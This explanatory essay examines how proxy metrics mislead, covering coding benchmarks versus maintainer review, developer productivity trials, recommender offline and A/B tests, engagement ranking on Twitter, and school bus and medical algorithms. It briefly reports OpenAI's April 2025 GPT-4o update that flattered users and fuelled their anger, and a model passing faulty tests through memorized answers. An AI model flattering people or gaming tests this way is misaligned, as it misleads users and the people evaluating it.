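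METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a human developer would need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

| Model | Tasks passed, of about 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
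| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in both the tests and the maintainers' reviews. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4, but METR found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. The benchmark scores did not reflect this difference, which would have given a project that cared about readable code good reason to prefer Opus 4.

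GPT-5's fall from second to joint last is uncertain. Most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate the time horizons, and it is confident only that the tests make them much too long. On these rough figures, six of the ten pairs of models keep their order, three swap places and one ties. That is too little data to show how well the ranking carries over in general, but it does not suggest that the ranking is worthless.

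METR says its results do not show that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a review. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest of the five models dates from September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said AI abilities were doubling every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would soon close.

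Acceptance at the first attempt is also a proxy for usefulness. A model's change that needs one comment from a reviewer and a minute's correction may still have saved hours of work, but METR counts it as a failure.

### Tests that reject correct work

The tests can also fail a change that an expert would accept. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%.

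One of the faulty tasks is to fix a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the task description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A second task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check for two others that the original developer fixed at the same time.

Such tasks matter most at the top of the ranking. If 16% of the benchmark's tasks are nearly impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit. A model can pass a faulty test if it saw the answer in training, so memorization could determine which of two leading models ranks first. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that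 was not clearly specified in the task description, and the model's written reasoning referred to the option's appearance in a later version of the software.

METR had assumed that changes that failed the tests would also fail review. Its maintainers checked 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one of the issues. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because a faulty test does harm only when it rejects a correct solution, and many failed changes are wrong. METR's 31 changes were also not a random sample.

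OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the tests are too strict, but some check so little that an incomplete change can pass. Engineers reviewed the suspect tasks, and for 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark, the problem they picked most often was weak tests.

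The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through luck, memorization or weak tests. Faulty tests can therefore make a score too high or too low, and a buyer cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Does AI save developers time?

A change that a maintainer would accept saves a developer time only if getting it from the model is quicker than writing it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly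 used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1 = 0.19

A task that would have taken two hours without AI therefore took about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

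Becker and colleagues measured time because AI can raise other measures of output without getting more done. Wordier code increases the number of lines, and splitting a job in two increases the number of changes. The developers listed their tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not affect the number of tasks.

METR notes that the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own. Yet the best method for these developers was to work without AI. People in Bean's medical experiment similarly identified conditions better without a chatbot. The trial of developers did not compare models with each other, so it gives no evidence about how they rank.

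The slowdown probably no longer holds. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

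Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes each and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 5.4 hours out of 20, or 27%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

The time a task takes has become harder to measure, because developers often work on something else while an AI agent finishes it. Some developers also said that the quality of their work, or the amount of documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Working faster also doesn't necessarily make the work more valuable to the same degree. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The first trial gives some reason to doubt such self-reports.

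### Twice as many changes at one company

Employers often count finished changes instead of hours. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

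Ten months after the order, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before it. AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

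The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, a tactic that Goodhart's law gives reason to suspect. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

However, counting merges captured the extra output but missed a decline in human review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. By the end of He's study, the share of the company's pull requests that any human reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer had fallen from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers did much of the reviewing instead. In METR's study, by contrast, an expert had read and approved every accepted change. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they did not directly measure defects or how hard the code will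 be to maintain.

Code written with AI often gets little review in other settings too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a set from GitHub, a website where developers share code, received no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment.

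The benefit also depended on the age of the codebase. In codebases the company had started since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older ones the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The developers in METR's first trial also worked on large, long-established projects. Results on new code may therefore be a poor guide for a company choosing a tool to use mostly on old code.

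### From code to programs people use

A merged change usually reaches users only when someone releases a new version of the program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage from writing to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks later. The table gives the increase for each type of tool. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together.

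| | Autocomplete | Agent that works alongside the developer | Agent that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

Developers tend to add new tools to the ones they already have, so Demirer and colleagues add up the tools' effects. Together, the tools raise commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. These figures are not quite comparable, because only the one for commits includes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

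Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work, such as reviewing and testing, that each stage requires. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Demirer and colleagues chose the numbers 0.75 and −3 to fit the results for autocomplete. If developers write twice as much code, *A* is 2, the next stage produces about 43% more, and the stage after that produces about 25% more. Even with unlimited code, the first term shrinks to zero and the next stage grows by at most 59%. The model is a simplification, as they stress, but it shows how a tool can be excellent at the task a benchmark measures and make little difference to the finished product.

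Users of Claude Code made 199% more commits and 29% more releases, the largest increases among three tools that work alongside a developer. Commits rose 94% for users of OpenAI's Codex and 43% for users of GitHub's own agent, while releases rose by close to zero for Codex users and 1% for users of GitHub's agent. Codex's clear lead over GitHub's agent in commits therefore brought no measurable lead in releases. But developers chose their own tools, and Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have attracted more sophisticated programmers.

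There is also some evidence that better models help more. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits rose sharply after the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 came out. He and colleagues looked for similar jumps at their company, but found one just as large in a month when no new model came out. The timing of a rise is therefore weak evidence that a particular model caused it.

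A release, in turn, is a proxy for software that people want. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received roughly as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Early downloads of new apps in Google's Android store and of new Chrome extensions did not rise either.

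These figures make it unlikely that AI tools have already produced a wave of popular new apps. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have yet to find them. App stores also leave out software that organisations write for themselves, such as a program that schedules nurses at one hospital, which could save staff hours every week. Download counts can also make an app look successful even if most people open it once and delete it.

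## Online platforms: predicted ratings, clicks and considered preferences

A platform can learn more about what people thought of a product from their ratings than from download counts. In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post and used customers' ratings of films, from one to five stars, to suggest what they might rent next. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict ratings with an error 10% lower than that of its own program, Cinematch.

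Netflix gave contestants about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,000 customers, and kept others back for testing. The metric was the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √((1/*n*) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Teams had cut the error by more than 8.5% within 18 months, as a contestant recalls in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, but no team won until September 2009. The winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, had lowered the error by 10.06%, from about 0.95 stars to 0.86, by blending the predictions of many models.

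Netflix never used the winning blend. In a 2012 blog post quoted in FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012), the company explained that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Its focus had also changed because customers were now streaming films, which let Netflix see what they watched and rely less on star ratings.

Netflix did adopt the two best models from an earlier entry, which had blended more than 100 models to lower the error by 8.43%. According to a blog by the software company MathWorks, Netflix first had to overcome limits on how much data the two models could handle. The winning blend's error was less than 0.02 stars lower than the earlier entry's. Netflix got useful methods from the contest, but the winning method was not the best one for Netflix once it considered what using it would take.

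### Accurate predictions and poor recommendations

Another problem, besides cost, was that users receive lists of items, not predicted ratings, as Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, two of whom worked at Netflix, pointed out in the preface to a 2012 workshop. A program can have a low error and still put the wrong film first. Suppose a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 3 stars. One program predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 3, for an RMSE of 0.45, and recommends the second film. Another predicts 4, 3 and 2, for an RMSE of 1, and recommends the first film, which she would like most.

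McNee, Riedl and Konstan raised a deeper objection in *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), published the year the contest began. They argued that the narrow focus on accuracy had harmed research on recommender systems. Researchers usually test a program by hiding some of a person's past choices and checking whether it can predict them. A travel program could do very well on such a test by listing cities the person has already visited and enjoyed, but that list would be of little use to them. McNee and his colleagues wanted researchers to start from what users need, which may include variety or a pleasant surprise.

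They called their own arguments informal. Measuring how often the most accurate program is the wrong choice requires testing several programs with real users.

### From recorded data to live users

Online platforms routinely score new methods on recorded behaviour in an offline test, then run A/B tests of the promising ones, giving some users the current system and others the new one. A textbook chapter, *Recommender Systems* (2023), notes that researchers have often found weak or no correlation between offline and A/B test results.

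*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on recorded data but the worst with live readers. A likely reason is that readers find popular stories by themselves, so the records contain many clicks on those stories, but recommending them adds little. Methods that followed what each reader was doing at the time raised the share of recommendations that readers clicked by up to 35%. *A comparative analysis of offline and online evaluations* also found that the two kinds of test often gave contradictory results for systems that recommend research papers.

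One problem is that the records cover only a tiny fraction of possible user-item pairs, mostly involving items that the old system showed. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) adds that the results depend on the researcher's choices, such as which users to leave out and how to split the data into training and test sets.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Amazon's product search. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking methods on live customers. For each pair, they merged the two methods' results into a single list and recorded which method's products people bought. This needs far fewer customers than an A/B test because each customer sees results from both methods. They then checked whether the winning method also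 scored higher on each of 36 offline metrics, calculated on about two million recorded searches.

One of the best metrics gives more credit for products near the top of the page. If a customer bought one product and the method had put it in place *j*, the method scores

1 / log₂(1 + *j*)

which is 1 for first place, ½ for third and ⅓ for seventh. In 101 of the pairs, one method was clearly better with live customers, and this metric picked it 98 times, or 97%.

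Amazon's result depended heavily on the metric. When Wang and colleagues replaced actual purchases with an estimate of how likely people were to buy each product, agreement fell to between 66% and 78%, even though the estimate corrected for a product's place on the page. The successful metrics and the live test both counted actual purchases. The study is therefore good evidence that recorded purchases predict which method will sell more, but it does not show whether customers were glad they bought the products.

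The image-sharing site Pinterest judged changes to its recommendations mainly by whether people saved more pictures. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that offline tests predicted clicks in A/B tests extremely well but had trouble predicting saves. A team that chose the method with the best offline score could therefore expect more clicks, but not necessarily more saves.

Companies can look for offline metrics that predict what they care about. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) gave several groups of customers at the German retailer OTTO recommendations tuned to different offline metrics. They found metrics that rose and fell with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) combined accuracy with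 measures of variety and surprise to predict live results.

Even a metric that predicts live results may be a poor guide when one method is only slightly ahead of another. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments. Better offline scores went with better performance in the simulations, but further improvements in offline score brought smaller and smaller gains, and the ranking of the recommenders changed with how much data they started with.

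### When the live test picks the wrong winner

People usually treat the A/B test as the final word. Konishi and Ushiku (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, show that it can choose the wrong method more often than an offline test, although it measures each method's performance more accurately. The reason lies in the error of the difference between two methods:

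variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the errors in the two estimates, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. In an A/B test, different people use A and B, so the errors are unrelated and ρ is zero. An offline test scores both methods on the same records. If those records happen to contain unusually keen shoppers, both scores come out too high, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them.

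An offline test can estimate each method's score less accurately than an A/B test and still rank the methods more reliably. Suppose method A is two points better than method B, and errors follow a bell curve. If an A/B test has a typical error of 3 points for each method, and the two errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of about 4.2 points, and B comes out ahead about 32% of the time. If an offline test has a typical error of 5 points for each method, but the two errors have a correlation of 0.95, the difference has a typical error of only 1.6 points, and B comes out ahead about 10% of the time.

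This works only if the records are not biased towards one of the methods. The records at swissinfo.ch were apparently biased towards popular stories, and comparing every method on the same records could not remove that bias.

### More use, less benefit

A larger A/B test would reduce random errors, but it would not help if the platform counts the wrong thing. Most platforms count what people do, but as *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) points out, someone may buy a recommended book and then rate it badly after reading it.

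Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which just from how much he ate. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

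In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She looks at a series of posts, and each post is worth *v* to her reflective self as long as she is still interested. After each post, there is a chance *q* that her interest lasts. Every post also costs her *W*, the value of what she could have been doing instead. With probability *p*, a post appeals to her impulsive self and she moves straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. On average, the number of posts she sees and her benefit are

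posts seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line comes from the posts she wanted to see, and the second from those she sees after she has lost interest. Let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.75. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses posts with a stronger pull on her impulsive self. In the last column, such posts are also more enjoyable, so *v* = 2 + *p*.

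| Pull (*p*) | Posts seen | Benefit if value is fixed | Benefit if value rises with pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |

When the value is fixed, every increase in use makes her worse off. Once *p* passes 0.8, her reflective self expects a loss and she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. The platform's managers would see her use rise steadily, which would look like an improvement, until she suddenly deleted her account.

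When the more tempting posts are also more enjoyable, use and benefit rise together at first, so banning everything tempting would be a mistake too. The managers cannot tell from session length alone which case they are in. If they improved the posts so that her interest lasted longer, raising *q* to 0.8 with no impulsive pull, she would also see five posts instead of four, but her benefit would be 5 instead of 3. An A/B test that counted posts would score the two changes equally.

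Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy, so the failure can happen without greed. Their model does not show how often this happens on real platforms.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gap on Twitter, now X. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. In its own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a plain list of recent posts from the accounts they followed.

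In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone and their own feelings, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological list, in standard deviations.

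| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

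Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, so the method that won Twitter's A/B tests also won on stated preferences. For political tweets the order reversed, but the difference of 0.18 is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the chronological list would be rated higher than one from the engagement ranking about 55% of the time.

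Milli and colleagues also tested a ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

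When several tweets had the same rating, keeping the less hostile ones sharply reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The result is limited because the researchers had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking, and people might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit recorded their immediate reactions, not any lasting change in their opinions.

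### The flattering chatbot

Asking people what they think is a poor safeguard if they answer immediately. ChatGPT users can rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be launched. The company's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discouraged flattery, but none of the tests it required before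 a launch measured this.

OpenAI went with these results over the testers' impression. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that the votes probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

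OpenAI then added tests for flattery and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes are sensible, but a tester's impression that something is "off" is hard to check, and experts who can overrule a test can also be wrong. OpenAI published no figures from its A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the flattering model or whether they would have come to dislike it in a longer test.

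### In defence of behaviour

The thumbs-up votes were statements of preference, and they misled OpenAI at least as badly as clicks might have. Economists have long preferred to study what people do rather than what they say. Two of their reasons, according to Milli and colleagues, are that what people say may not predict how they behave and that people may give the answer they think the researcher wants to hear. People also partly form their preferences when someone asks about them.

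A man who tells a film service that he wants documentaries may watch comedies every evening after work. Kleinberg and colleagues would assume that his real preferences are the ones he holds on reflection. But perhaps he likes to think of himself as someone who watches documentaries, and the comedies are exactly what he needs. In that case, a service that recommended documentaries because he asked for them would serve him worse.

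Some behaviour, such as choosing which accounts to follow, also matches what people say about themselves quite well. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' stated values, while the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with them.

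The mismatch may be caused by the weight that X's ranking gives to replies. Likes had a correlation with people's stated values of 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and reposts had one of 0.41 and 0.28. For replies it was −0.07 and 0.06, probably because people often reply to argue. Yet according to code that X published in 2023, its ranking could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The sample was small (961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people), and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies caused the mismatch. But if they are right, X could serve its users better by giving more weight to other behaviour, without surveying them.

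Platforms can also combine the two kinds of evidence. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, the experts agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in a ranking can make people more likely to keep using a platform. In that case, what people say is consistent with what they do over a longer period.

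Whether someone comes back next month is better evidence of how much a feed benefits her than whether she looks at one more post, because her reflective self has more influence over that choice. But return visits are still a coarse measure. In the two-selves example with a fixed value, the user keeps returning whether her benefit is 4 or 1, since either is better than staying away. A platform that ranked its feeds by return visits would reject the feed that made her quit, but it would score the feeds with benefits of 4 and 1 the same.

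## Case reports from hospitals, schools, delivery routes and weather forecasting

A family can't leave a city's school timetable as easily as someone tired of a feed can delete an account. In December 2017, parents in Boston objected at City Hall to a school timetable that researchers had optimised by computer, and the school district withdrew it within weeks.

### Start times and buses in Boston

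The district wanted high schools to start later, so that teenagers could sleep longer, and elementary schools to finish before dark. It also had to limit the cost of its buses. One bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times, so changing one school's start time affects the others. After winning the district's competition to design cheaper bus routes, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a model that chose all the schools' start times together.

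The plan did very well on these objectives. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, it would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. It would also have saved $12 million a year.

But the plan changed the start time at 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) reported parents' objections that earlier finishes would leave them paying for after-school care. The $12 million would have gone to the district, not to the families paying for childcare. Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* described a girl with chronic lung disease who gets her breakfast slowly through a feeding tube overnight, a routine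 her family could not easily move. The superintendent wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

The district did use the same researchers' bus routes, which let it run 7% fewer buses in the summer of 2017. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) point out in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* that officials checked and adjusted the routes first. New start times can disrupt families more than new routes do, because they can change parents' working hours and not just the location of a child's bus stop.

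### The first day of school in Louisville

Dimitris Bertsimas, the professor who led the MIT team, also co-founded the company AlphaRoute. In 2023 it planned the bus routes for the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, which had about 65,000 daily riders and too few drivers. The main objective was to reduce the number of routes, and the plan cut them from 730 to 600. If ridership stayed the same, the average route had to carry about 22% more riders.

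On the first day, some children waited for buses that never came and others got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district closed its schools for more than a week. According to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office failures* (2024), independent auditors found that AlphaRoute had asked how many seconds to allow at each stop, and that it allowed 30 even though a district employee had answered "60?". On a route with 12 stops, that difference alone would make a bus six minutes late, and the plan had many pupils arriving only five minutes before the bell. The auditors also found that the plan left out thousands of stops and that managers had ignored warnings from staff.

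AlphaRoute disputes much of this. In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), the company says that it delivered a final plan in May and that the district then asked for a new one with new data. The auditors stand by their report. The superintendent said that staff had not allowed enough time for stops added later, and that the new schedule had no room for error. The spare minutes in the old schedule had absorbed delays, but they counted as waste under the objective. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, doubts that AI was the problem and blames the choice of what to optimise.

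The district later stopped providing buses for most pupils at its magnet schools, which offer specialised programmes to children from the whole area. The auditors had warned that this would be inequitable.

### Amazon's delivery routes

Amazon's software planned efficient routes, but drivers often departed from them. Amazon Science's *Winning Last Mile Challenge team addresses problem of combining mathematical routes with driver knowledge* explains that drivers know about parking, congestion and blocked roads, which the software did not capture.

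In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a contest with a different objective. Contestants received 6,112 routes that drivers had followed in five American cities and had to predict the order of stops on 3,072 others, all of which Amazon rated as high quality. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as capturing what experienced drivers know about convenience and safety as well as speed.

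In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), the winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, calculated the quickest possible tour for 1,107 of the good routes. These tours averaged 10,853 seconds, while the drivers' own tours averaged 12,250 seconds, 12.9% or about 23 minutes longer. The team's program could find the quickest tour for all 1,107 routes in 20 seconds each on a laptop, so computing it was not the obstacle. The drivers had started from tours proposed by Amazon, which may already have allowed for things other than travel time, so the gap doesn't measure how far drivers strayed from their instructions.

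Travel also took less than half of the drivers' time. The average route in the contestants' data had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, of which 3.6 were spent travelling. A driver who saved ten seconds at each stop, perhaps by parking on the right side of the street, would make up the 23 minutes.

Cook and his colleagues looked for rules that good drivers seemed to follow, such as finishing one zone before starting the next. Their program then chose among candidate tours by the lowest value of

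*v*(*T*) = 1500 × pen(*T*) + len(*T*)

where len(*T*) is the travel time of tour *T* in seconds and pen(*T*) measures how badly the tour breaks the rules. One unit of penalty therefore counts as much as 25 minutes of driving.

Similarity to experienced drivers' routes is also a proxy. Amazon rated fewer than half of the 6,112 routes as high quality, so the drivers' choices were not always the best. Some may have been habit. Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last-mile delivery* found that three out of four deliveries at a soft drinks company did not follow the planned sequence, and cites survey research in which drivers tended to repeat familiar routes. The contest compared tours with old records, so it could not show whether drivers would have followed the winning tours or finished earlier.

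Later work again took travel time into account. In *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the quickest route their solver found takes 172 minutes and the driver's takes 177. A third route takes 174.5 minutes and is more like the driver's than the quickest one is. Mesa and colleagues propose showing planners several such compromises, much as Brill wanted planners to see several good plans.

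### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an eye specialist to review. Google developed a program to grade the photographs on the spot, aiming to match specialists' grades. Similar programs had already reached specialist-level accuracy on recorded images.

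One of the tests, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme, all clear enough to grade. In a clinic, a photograph may be too dark or blurred to grade, and the nurse then has to take another or refer the patient to a specialist.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected how well it worked, how nurses did their jobs and what patients experienced. Those conditions don't affect a score on recorded, gradable images.

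Unusable photographs could change which program is best. Suppose one program can grade only 80% of the photographs taken in a clinic and is right about 95% of those. It gives a correct answer for 76 patients in 100. A second program that can grade 95% of the photographs and is right about 92% of those gives a correct answer for about 87. A benchmark made up of clear photographs would rank the first program higher.

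The program did better in a larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, which covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Its accuracy in identifying sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. This suggests that the problems Beede and colleagues described came more from the service around the program than from errors in reading good photographs. However, specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study doesn't show how patients would have fared with the program alone. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included unusable images and poor eyesight as well as eye disease.

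### A health score that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. One program, which affected millions of patients, based each patient's risk score on the predicted cost of their care. The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the research, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

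An algorithm for choosing which patients get extra help did not always choose the sickest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The disparity arose because the algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

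Suppose a programme has room for two of these three patients:

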